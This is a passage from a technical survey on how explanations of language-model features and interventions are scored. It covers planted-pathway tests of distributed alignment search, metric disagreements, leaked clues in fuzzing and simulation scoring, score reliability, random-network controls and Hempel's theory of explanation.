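Until researchers could check individual interventions, it was unclear how often this happens in real models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they did not change the models' behavior. The researchers could then switch the pathways off to see which interventions had depended on them. They were especially interested in distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it produces the expected answer. When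 the task was to choose "he" or "she" and the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the method's successes came mostly from those pathways. The search found them because they were easier to use than the model's own mechanism.

On the same task, two common measures of how far an altered activation is from natural ones did worse than chance at picking out the false successes. Holding later neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs, and measuring how much of the decision disappeared, worked better. This test detected false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 or more for pathways that took neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

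Liu and Chen also checked whether successful interventions in unmodified models depended on neurons outside their natural range. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions did. When they barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. On the planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of the false successes that took neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of the others. The low rate in unmodified models is therefore evidence against only the false successes that take neurons out of range.

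Much of the risk of being misled by an intervention test comes from searching for the intervention. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly weak assumptions that a flexible enough translation between activations and the steps of an algorithm can make any network appear to implement any algorithm. They reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. An experimenter who tests a fixed neuron or feature has no translation to adjust, so this result doesn't undermine Huang and colleagues' test or intervention scoring.

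Even a sound intervention may support several accounts of what a unit does. In an example Hu and colleagues take from neuroscience, temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits, so the disruption shows that the region affects those circuits, not that it produces the song. For neural networks, Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component performs, which later quantities should change if it is altered, and which should stay the same. This is a much stricter test than checking whether the output changes in a way that fits a one-word description.

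Researchers who use interventions still need to check when a component is active. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an attention head that an earlier study of a small model's mechanisms had labeled a "previous-token head". On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

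## When the standards rank the same explanations differently

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" fires on 100 texts in a million, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop". The feature is inactive on another 900 texts that contain "stop" in other settings, such as "bus stop". EleutherAI describes two ways to get this feature wrong. A broad explanation, "the word *stop*", picks out all 100 active texts and the 900 inactive ones. A narrow explanation, "*stop* after *don't*", picks out 60 of the active texts and no inactive ones. Assume for now that the scorer applies both explanations without mistakes and that every activation is either 1 or 0.

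When both lists contain only ones and zeros, the formula for the correlation becomes

r = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For a feature this rare, the correlation r is very close to √(precision × recall). The broad explanation has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so its correlation is 0.32. The narrow one has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so its correlation is 0.77.

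Balanced accuracy reverses the order. On the same million texts, the narrow explanation scores 0.80 and the broad one 0.9995, although nine out of ten texts the broad one picks out are false positives.

The measures disagree because they count false alarms differently, not because some test prediction and others test distinguishing. F1 needs only yes-or-no verdicts, yet it favors the narrow explanation, 0.75 to 0.18, as correlation does. Correlation and F1 compare the 900 false alarms with the 100 correct hits, while balanced accuracy compares them with the 999,900 inactive texts, so they barely lower its score.

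### Changing the sample

Having a language model judge a million texts for each feature would cost far too much, so researchers use small samples. The table shows how the two explanations' scores change with the sample. In each cell, the broad explanation's score comes first.

| Texts in the test | Correlation | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one million | 0.32 / 0.77 | 0.18 / 0.75 | 0.9995 / 0.80 |
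| 100 active, 100 random inactive | 1.00 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.80 |
| 100 active, 100 inactive with "stop" | undefined / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.80 |

The middle row shows the most likely result. There is a 91% chance that none of the 100 random inactive texts contains "stop", in which case the broad explanation looks perfect. In the last row, the broad explanation predicts activity everywhere. Because its predictions are all identical, they have no correlation with the actual activations, and its balanced accuracy is at chance level.

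All three measures rank the explanations the same way within each of the two small samples, but that ranking changes when hard negatives replace random inactive texts. The choice of inactive texts can therefore matter more than the choice between predicting and distinguishing.

Correlation and F1 also depend on the number of inactive texts in the sample. Both treat precision and recall alike, so the broad explanation, which has perfect recall, scores higher as long as its precision in the sample is above 0.6, the narrow explanation's recall. With 100 active texts, its precision stays above 0.6 until the sample includes about 74,000 random inactive texts. The expected value of balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the number of inactive texts.

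Oikarinen and colleagues point out that researchers can safely oversample active inputs if they correct for it afterwards. In the example, each of the 100 random inactive texts would have to count 9,999 times. This correction removes the bias but leaves the estimate very noisy. The broad explanation's true precision is 0.1, but the sample usually contains no false alarms, which gives an estimate of 1. If it contains one, the estimate drops to about 0.01. Researchers would need about 3,300 random inactive texts for a 95% chance of including even one of the broad explanation's false alarms.

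It takes less work to draw 100 of the 900 inactive texts that contain "stop" and count each of them nine times, which gives the correct precision. But the tester has to know how common such texts are. A word search can establish this for "stop", but not for a looser idea such as reluctance.

Without that correction, hard negatives can mislead in the other direction. If only nine inactive texts in the million contained "stop", and a tester used those nine as the negatives, the broad explanation's balanced accuracy would still be 0.50, although it would now be right about 100 of the 109 texts it picks out. Its correlation on the whole corpus would be 0.96, compared with 0.77 for the narrow explanation. Hard negatives show that an explanation fails to distinguish two kinds of text, but not how often that error would occur in practice.

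### A perfect score with half the claims wrong

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses the same reasoning in a short proof about OpenAI's simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". On a test where the two years appear equally often, the explanation has a precision of 0.5.

The simulation score uses five texts on which the neuron fires most strongly and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", so the explanation is right about them. It can go wrong only if a random text contains "2001". If a share n of all texts do, the chance that this happens at least once is

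1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of exposure is about 0.5%. The explanation would get a perfect score more than 99% of the time, provided the scorer applies it correctly and the neuron always fires equally strongly on "2000". For the broad explanation of the "stop" feature, the chance of exposure is about the same, at 0.45%.

The proof depends on the five random texts, so it would also apply to a discriminative test that used them. Even 100 random negatives would include a "2001" less than 10% of the time. But correlation would expose the error on the evenly split test, because the explanation predicts the same activation for both years.

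The precision of 0.5 also depends on how the testers chose the texts. If "2001" were ten times rarer than "2000" in ordinary writing, the explanation would be correct for ten out of every eleven texts it picked out there. Huang and colleagues want an explanation to hold for whatever it describes, which is reasonable if someone may later apply it to unfamiliar text. The error rate in the corpus is more useful to someone who will apply the explanation only to similar text.

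Published labels contain similar errors. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that Neuronpedia, the online catalogue, labeled as web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature. The feature responded to material about the programming language Dart, and texts written from a label that named Dart and some of its components activated it strongly. A test that used random texts as negatives would rarely have revealed the problem, since few of them would give instructions for web development.

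Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to measure how common such errors are. They use SAE features to identify AI-written text, and show users the features' descriptions as reasons for each verdict. Their hypothetical example is a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, nothing shows the explainer that "Hello" is needed, and the scorer has no text on which omitting it would matter, so the incomplete description gets a perfect score.

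In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of the descriptions into search patterns, which a computer can match against text without further judgement. About half of the descriptions were almost exactly right, with an F1 of at least 99.5%. The rest were too broad to varying degrees. The method suits features for particular words and punctuation, which are common in this detector, but would be much harder to use for a feature about tone or intention. It also works only if the search pattern captures what the description means.

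### Damaging the labels on purpose

The "stop" example compares only three measures, but Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18, using the two kinds of label damage described earlier. The missing labels test removes half of the positive labels, and the extra labels test doubles the number of positive labels. The score should fall in both tests.

They count a change as detected if the score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a measure must detect more than 90% of the changes in both tests, both on real units from image and language models and on simulated units. The simulated units match their concept perfectly and fire on anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. The table gives the results on real units for 11 of the measures.

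| Measure | Standard | Missing labels detected | Extra labels detected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | predictive | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | predictive | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | predictive | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |
| Rank correlation | predictive | 64.1% | 49.2% | fail |
| F1 | discriminative | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| Intersection over union | discriminative | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
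| AUPRC | discriminative | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| Balanced accuracy | discriminative | 98.7% | 53.7% | fail |
| AUROC | discriminative | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| Recall | discriminative | 98.7% | 0% | fail |
| Precision | discriminative | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |

Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages. Intersection over union is TP / (TP + FP + FN) and always ranks explanations in the same order as F1. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, averages precision over levels of recall as the scorer's cut-off for "active" changes.

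Only these five measures passed, two of them predictive and three discriminative, so neither standard is sound or unsound as a whole. Balanced accuracy and AUROC, the usual measures for detection, failed, as did correlation on the mixture of top and random inputs that OpenAI used.

Most of the failures have the same cause, which is that they handle rare concepts badly. If a unit fires on a share γ of inputs and its explanation is perfect, doubling the number of positive labels lowers balanced accuracy by

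γ / [2(1 − γ)]

When γ is close to one half, the fall is almost 0.5. For a feature like "stop", which fires on one text in 10,000, it is 0.00005. F1 falls by a third in both cases.

Balanced accuracy does fall, but too little to be useful. On the output neurons of one image classifier, Oikarinen and colleagues found that it detected 23% of the extra labels when the required drop in score was the usual 0.001. It detected nearly all of them at 0.0001 and 4% at 0.01. With a few hundred texts, differences this small would be impossible to distinguish from noise.

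The errors in real explanations may not be random. An overly broad description of a "dog" neuron would be "animal", not dogs plus an arbitrary set of other pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test on one classifier using each concept's next broader category. They call the results essentially identical. The same measures passed, but some of the failing ones did noticeably better. Balanced accuracy detected 65% of the changes, up from none, and AUROC detected 52%, up from 17%.

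The tests also don't cover a discriminative score with well-chosen hard negatives. Balanced accuracy fails because false positives are a tiny share of all inactive inputs. Hard negatives make them a large share of the inactive inputs tested, so balanced accuracy could drop to 0.50 for the broad "stop" explanation.

Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good measure, and cosine similarity shows why. When they added the same constant to every activation of a set of units, which the next layer of a network could easily cancel out, cosine similarity went from the best measure at identifying the units' correct concepts to the worst. The other measures performed as before. Correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts the average.

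A full evaluation requires judging every input, which is a lot of work when people do the judging. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating recall from highly activating inputs and precision from new inputs generated from the explanation, then combining the two into an F1 score. This takes less work than judging a large random sample, but the precision estimate depends on which examples the generating model writes.

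### Differences in strength

So far, the "stop" feature has fired with the same strength every time. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that it fires at a strength of 10 on 50 texts with "don't stop" and at a strength of 1 on 50 texts with "won't stop". The explanation "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" is now a perfect classifier, with a balanced accuracy and an F1 of 1 on any sample.

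It gives no indication of strength, so the best a scorer can do is to predict the average, 5.5, for all 100 active texts. The standard deviation among them is 4.5. By the formula given earlier for a two-valued predictor, the share of variance that this captures is

5.5² / (5.5² + 4.5²) = 0.60

The correlation is the square root of this, 0.77. Paulo and colleagues argued that a yes-or-no predictor could capture most of a rare feature's variance. Here it captures only a small majority, leaving 40% unexplained.

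The narrow explanation also had a correlation of 0.77 in the first example, where it missed 40 of the 100 active texts. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether an explanation misses many active texts or finds them all and ignores how strong each activation is, but adding a discriminative score would show this.

Now compare the complete explanation with the narrow one, "*stop* after *don't*", which covers only the 50 strong cases. The narrow explanation has a recall of 0.5, a balanced accuracy of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.67, so every discriminative measure that takes account of missed cases puts it second. But its correlation is

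(50 × 10) / √[(50 × 10² + 50 × 1²) × 50] = 0.995

leaving out the averages, which are close to zero for so rare a feature. Correlation thus puts the narrow explanation far ahead of the complete one, 0.995 to 0.77. No change of sample is involved this time. The two standards disagree because the weak cases make up half of the active texts but only 1% of the sum of squared activations.

Which ranking is right depends on whether the weak activations matter. The narrow explanation is the better summary if they are little more than noise, but a bad one for someone who wants to know everything that activates the feature. Weak activations can also add up. Oikarinen and Weng found that most of a neuron's effect in an image classifier came from inputs outside its top 10%.

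An explanation that mentioned both cases and their strengths would have a correlation of 1 and a balanced accuracy of 1. Leaving out the strengths would lower its score only on the predictive standard, where the correlation would fall to 0.77.

Dugan and colleagues use a test that lies between the two standards. They sort documents into several levels of activation, plus one for inactive documents, and have the scorer guess the level of each. The score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true levels. As in detection, the scorer only has to choose from a short list, but an explanation also gets credit for indicating how strong the activation is. The score uses only the order of the levels, so it doesn't measure how much stronger one level is than the next. Testing for strength also doesn't make up for missing hard negatives, since the descriptions from this same procedure often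 turned out to be too broad.

### Finding the text or finding the word

Tests can also rank explanations differently when they use the same sample and activation strength matters little. Paulo and colleagues scored 800 explanations with several tests, using 100 active and 100 random inactive texts for each feature. Simulation had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing but only 0.44 with detection. The correlation between fuzzing and detection, which both follow the discriminative standard, was 0.73. Simulation and fuzzing depend on which words activate the feature, while detection depends only on which texts do. In this comparison, that difference seems to have mattered more than whether the scorer gave numbers or yes-or-no judgments.

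One explanation described verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognized the right verbs when they were marked, but the explanation described the context too vaguely to show which sentences would activate the feature. Another explanation, for web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the scorer to tell a marked address from other marked words, while simulation required it to predict which parts of the address were active.

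Some of the disagreement comes from the scorer. On a smaller set of 100 features, Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for simulation only. The rank correlation between simulation and detection rose from 0.31 to 0.38, and between simulation and fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75.

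## Whether a high score is evidence about the explanation

A scorer is given the test texts along with the explanation, and the way the testers cut and marked those texts can reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how high a score is possible from such clues alone.

### Counting the marks

Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for features of GPT-2 small. In each run, a language model read an explanation and a set of texts, usually 20 active and five inactive, and judged whether the marked words in each text fitted the explanation. Chen took 1,001 runs on 500 random features and judged the same texts with simple rules that ignored both the explanation and the words.

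The marks alone were enough to tell active texts from inactive ones. In an active text, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 of the highest in that text. An inactive text has no such tokens, so the software marks tokens at random. The number it marks is the average number of tokens with any activation in the active texts, rounded up. Tokens with some activation outnumber those that reach the 0.3 cut-off, so inactive texts get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 for active texts. Suppose every active text has three active tokens, but only one of them reaches the cut-off. Each active text then has one mark and each inactive text has three, so they can be told apart by counting the marks.

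Answering "no" when a text has exactly n marks, and "yes" otherwise, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models, which had the explanation, averaged 0.838. This rule requires n, which the software computes from the activations. A second rule, which doesn't use n, is to answer "no" when a text has as many marks as any other text in the run. It scored 0.905. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 more features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models 0.844. On 27 runs for a Gemma model, the second rule's lead was too uncertain to establish that it did better than the language models.

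Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring software. The software also reproduced the stored order of the texts in every run, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.

The current version of EleutherAI's software has a different flaw. It marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every inactive text, but Chen found a mark there in only 4.3% of active texts. A rule that checks only whether this token is marked scored 0.978. The texts in detection have no marks, so this kind of rule can't work there.

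Simulation has a similar problem when the test uses Neuronpedia's stored texts. The software cuts most of them to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the activation peaks on the middle token in 91% of the active texts. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others, whatever the feature, gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations.

### Finding the text and finding the word

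OpenAI's simulation tests mix strongly activating texts with random ones, which gives a scorer two ways to do well. It can predict higher values throughout the active texts, or it can find the active words within them. Chen separates the two contributions to the correlation:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, computed after subtracting each text's average from its real and predicted activations. r_b is the correlation between the texts' real and predicted averages. η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

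Suppose a test has two texts of four tokens each, and one token in the first text has an activation of 8 while all the others have 0. A scorer predicts 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second. These predictions don't single out the active token, so the first term is zero, but the correlation is still 0.38. This is η, the highest correlation that any prediction can achieve without distinguishing between tokens in the same text.

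For 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. Someone who knew only each text's average activation would have scored higher than GPT-4. Chen points out that the between-text part of a score can be legitimate, since a good explanation should indicate which texts activate the neuron. But this part measures much the same ability as detection. A simulation score on mixed texts is therefore partly a discriminative score, and readers can't tell from the single number how large that part is.

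The difference can affect comparisons. Chen also ran the test with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197, a lead of 0.037 over GPT-4. Of that lead, 0.027 came from telling texts apart and 0.010 from finding the right words. When Chen used rank correlation instead, Jev had no detectable lead.

### Did the scorers use the clues?

A rule that counts marks can beat a scorer that ignores them. To test whether a scorer had used the marks, Chen gave the inactive texts mark patterns taken from active texts and changed nothing else. The counting rule's score fell to chance. Llama 3.1 70B, which had produced about half of the stored scores, still scored about 0.86, so it had not relied on the number or position of the marks.

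The other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was no longer available for this test. In the stored runs, it had accepted active texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, compared with 4 points for Llama. Gemini may have learned to treat a mark in the middle as a sign of an active text, although texts whose activation peaks elsewhere may also be harder to judge. The number of marks does not seem to have affected either model's answers.

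Even without the clues in the marks, the scorer can still get clues from the words. It sees five texts at a time, and most of them share whatever activates the feature. Paulo and Belrose's intruder tests showed that language models can often find the odd one out without an explanation. A more direct control is to give the scorer another feature's explanation and see whether the score drops sharply.

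Chen did this for simulation with new texts from the web, cut at random offsets so that the peak could be anywhere. Across 49 features, Jev's correlation was 0.331 with the real explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one. Predicting the middle token scored 0.003. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanation and 0.019 with a shuffled one. Most of Jev's score, 0.285, came from within the texts. In a detection test on 50 features, Jev's balanced accuracy was 0.80 with the real explanation and 0.50 with a shuffled one. Scorers can therefore use an explanation under either standard.

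This control is easy to pass because the shuffled explanation usually describes something unrelated. For a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't", the explanation "the word *stop*" would pass even though it is too broad. To test whether an explanation is specific, a tester could instead swap in the explanation of a similar feature.

Chen did not find that the clues led to wrong rankings. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the stored texts and the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test planned in advance detected no harm from the clues. It isn't clear how sensitive that test was. When Chen planted a clue in half of the features, the test detected no harm in any of 200 trials, but the planted clue had barely changed the ranking.

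Chen also re-examined a published comparison in which an SAE with 131,000 features had a median fuzzing score of 0.76 and one with 16,000 had 0.73. Removing the clues changed the gap in Llama's scores by only 0.004. However, Llama's scores didn't reproduce the published gap, because the smaller SAE scored slightly higher both with and without the clues, by an amount that could be chance. The test therefore gives no reason to reject published rankings, but it doesn't confirm them.

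The size of a score is harder to interpret. Jev averaged 0.478 on the stored texts and 0.331 on the new ones. In a separate experiment, Chen varied text length and the position of the peak independently. Texts of 17 tokens scored 0.084 higher than texts of 64 tokens, and centering the peak did not raise scores. So simulation scores from texts of different lengths are not comparable, even for the same explanations.

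### Scoring the same feature again

If a score reflects the quality of an explanation, a second test of the same feature should give a similar result. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* on SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the corpus, the random sample of activating texts, the explainer or the wording of the explanation. They always used Gemini Flash as the scorer.

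They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score changes from one test to the next. If it is 0.03 and the variance between features is 0.01, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25. An ICC near 1 means that the scores mostly reflect lasting differences between features. Van der Ben and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.5 as poor. In each cell of the table, the result for Pythia comes first.

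| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random sample | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that detection is the most stable measure overall and that fuzzing is unreliable throughout. Fuzzing's low stability under rewording is especially worrying, because a paraphrase shouldn't change how good an explanation is. But detection is stable only compared with the other measures. With a new random sample, all the measures did poorly, and fuzzing did better than detection on both models.

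Simulation scores were the least consistent across samples. A feature's score on one sample did not predict its score on the next, and the ten best features on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random sets would. The top ten by detection score were no more stable. Choosing the best-explained features from a single test is therefore mostly a matter of luck.

These choices also affected scores more than the design of the SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, while the SAE's design accounted for less than 7%. Across both models and all measures, the design's share never exceeded 11%.

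Some of the variation may be legitimate, since a feature for programming code should score differently on Wikipedia than on code. That can't be the whole explanation, because rankings also changed between two corpora of general web text. However, each corpus was small, with 10,000 texts of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens in all, whereas Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. More texts per feature would probably make the scores more stable. The ICC is also low when the features are all about equally well explained, even if the measurement is fairly precise. The study also used only one scorer and one layer of each model.

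Averages over many features are much more stable than individual scores. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a detection-style test five times on one SAE with different random seeds. The scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of more than 0.016 between two single runs is unlikely to be due to chance.

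That threshold accounts for noise in the test but not in the training of the SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of an SAE, differing in one setting, and repeated the training three times for each. The differences between the variants' detection scores couldn't be distinguished from noise. So a difference of 0.02 between two SAEs may be repeatable but unrelated to their design.

### Random networks and random features

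An explanation's high score can be accurate and the explanation can still mislead people about the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model explain and score the features. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the fuzzing scores for the random and trained networks overlapped. As a control, they fed a trained network random noise in place of each word, with new noise each time a word appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance.

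This control suggests why random networks score so well. Even with random weights, a network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that word. If a feature fires on "stop", the explanation "the word *stop*" is correct and should score well, but the score isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

Heap and colleagues found signs of this difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. Features from random networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features there represented more abstract properties, but the fuzzing scores didn't reflect this change.

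The result doesn't hold among the smaller Pythia models, where random networks scored noticeably worse than trained ones. Earlier work on one-layer language models had also found a clear difference between the two. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In the version closest to an ordinary SAE, training could adjust each feature's direction only slightly from a random starting point. That version scored almost as high as fully trained SAEs on a detection-style test.

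These features were only partly random. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. More importantly, the part of the SAE that determines when each feature fires was trained without restriction, and the explanations describe when features fire. When the researchers fixed that part at random values and trained the directions instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The test also used random inactive texts instead of hard negatives.

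An intervention test didn't distinguish the SAEs any better. It measured whether editing features could change one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. The partly random SAE scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72. The researchers present these results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs themselves.

A high score on a harder test may be better evidence. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of language models that predict the outcomes of clinical trials, compared SAE features with features from an untrained dictionary of the same size. On one prediction task, 46% of SAE features and 20% of untrained ones passed a standard test of their names. On a harder test, 25% and 4% passed, so SAE features went from passing about twice as often as untrained ones to about six times as often.

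Researchers can also check whether a feature reappears when they retrain the SAE from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. Features that reappeared in nearly every run had higher detection scores than those that almost never did, and removing them damaged the model's predictions much more. The less stable features were mostly about surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. But some of them still had perfect detection scores, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear.

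### When the feature has no pattern

Combining several explainers and scores doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *DECODE* collected explanations from three language models for 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B and scored each explanation by fuzzing, detection and embedding, which gave nine scores per feature. Three interpretability researchers each sorted about a hundred features into five categories, including well-explained features and noisy ones, whose activating texts had no common pattern. A simple classifier then extended their judgements to the remaining features.

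The researchers compared the results with a reference set of 233 features. A rule that used only fixed thresholds, mostly for the scores, classed 58% of the noisy features as well explained and identified only 10% as noisy, while the experts identified 67% to 87%. The rule failed partly because it accepted average scores above 0.35, even though chance is 0.5.

Over all five categories, the rule had an average F1 of 0.36. Individual experts scored only slightly higher, at 0.37 to 0.41, mainly because the classifier extended their judgements badly to other features. On the features they had judged themselves, they scored 0.60 to 0.65. The three experts' combined labels scored 0.62. One of the study's authors produced the reference labels with Claude Opus 4.8, so they are careful judgements but not an independent ground truth.

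Two of the three experts largely ignored the scores, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgement as a result. In one case, the experts could see a problem that the scores did not show. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which activated a second feature. Both explanations looked accurate, and an expert could see the arbitrary boundary between the features only by comparing them side by side.

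### Controls for different claims

To show that a score depends on the explanation, Chen proposes comparing it with the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. The model should score higher than the rule when given the real explanation, but not when given a shuffled one. The first condition is stricter than necessary, because Llama failed it on texts with revealing marks even though it hadn't used the marks. Where possible, it is better to remove the clues that such a rule could use. For fuzzing, this means giving inactive texts the same mark patterns as active ones. For simulation, it means cutting texts at random offsets and reporting the within-text part of the correlation separately. Detection needs no correction for marks, but it still needs the comparison with a shuffled explanation and well-chosen hard negatives.

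A claim about an individual feature requires several random samples. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend an ICC of at least 0.5 across repeated tests, and at least twice as much overlap between the top features as chance would produce. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, the number of activating examples and how they chose them, the number of samples, and the exact explainer. They regard passing these checks as a minimum, since a measure can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. A claim that one SAE design is better than another also requires a difference larger than the variation between training runs.

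To support a claim that a network has learned something, researchers should run the same test on a random network or an untrained set of features. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect whether a model had undergone a certain kind of training, then repeated the whole analysis with random directions, which worked just as well. The training was still detectable, but detecting it could no longer count as evidence that the SAE's features were meaningful.

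In some models, a single direction accounts for almost all the variance in the activations, so a method can get a very high reconstruction score by rebuilding little besides that direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The remedy is to report the score with the dominant direction removed. This control would also be useful for NLAs, although they scale every activation to length 1, which may already reduce the problem.

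## Whether predicting or distinguishing amounts to explaining

If a description still scores well under these controls, it fits the feature's activations, but it may not explain them. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s whether predicting something amounts to explaining it. Their test cases involve barometers, flagpoles and diseases, but most have counterparts among feature descriptions.

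An explanation of why a feature fired on a certain text will mention something in the text, as "fires on *stop* after *don't*" does. That description doesn't explain why the model behaved as it did, though an explanation of the behavior may mention the feature.

### Explaining by deducing

Philosophers developed most later theories of explanation in response to Hempel and Oppenheim's. Their paper *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) treats an explanation as an argument. Its premises are general laws and statements about particular conditions, and its conclusion describes the event. For example, when someone puts a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury first drops and then rises. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when heated, that mercury expands more, and that glass conducts heat poorly. It follows that the glass expands first and leaves more room for the mercury,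 which drops until the heat reaches it.

A sound explanation has to meet four conditions:

1. The description of the event follows logically from the premises.
2. The premises include general laws, and the conclusion would not follow without them.
3. Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the premises.
4. The premises are true.

A feature description can serve as the law. Suppose the law is that a feature fires on "stop" whenever "don't" or "won't" comes before it, and the condition is that a text reads "please don't stop". Then it follows that the feature fires on this text. A scorer applies roughly this inference to each new text. Philosophers would call the conclusion a prediction whether it is a number or a yes-or-no answer, so their arguments about prediction also apply to the discriminative standard.

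Requiring an explanation to cite a law rules out some descriptions that are true of every text in a corpus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives two examples from Hempel. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" can explain why a certain gas expanded. "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" can't explain why one member is bald, even if it is true, because it is only a coincidence. The same problem arises with Dugan and colleagues' hypothetical "Tom" feature. If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the corpus, the description "fires on *Tom*" is true of every text there, but only by coincidence, so it is not a law.

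Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that an explanation's premises have strong evidence behind them. They rejected this because an explanation would then be correct until unfavorable evidence turned up and incorrect afterward. They preferred to say that it had never been correct. By the same reasoning, a description that scores perfectly on one corpus and fails on the next was wrong all along, and its first score was misleading evidence.

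Hempel and Oppenheim also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. An argument is an explanation if someone supplies the premises after the event, and a prediction if they supply them before it. An explanation is therefore not fully adequate unless someone who had the premises in time could have used them to predict the event. Saying that a car overturned because a tire burst at high speed fails this test, since many cars don't overturn when a tire bursts. Hempel and Oppenheim would count it as an incomplete explanation that indicates, at best, a correlation worth investigating. The label "technical information or official documentation", from Choi and colleagues' comparison, is incomplete in the same way.

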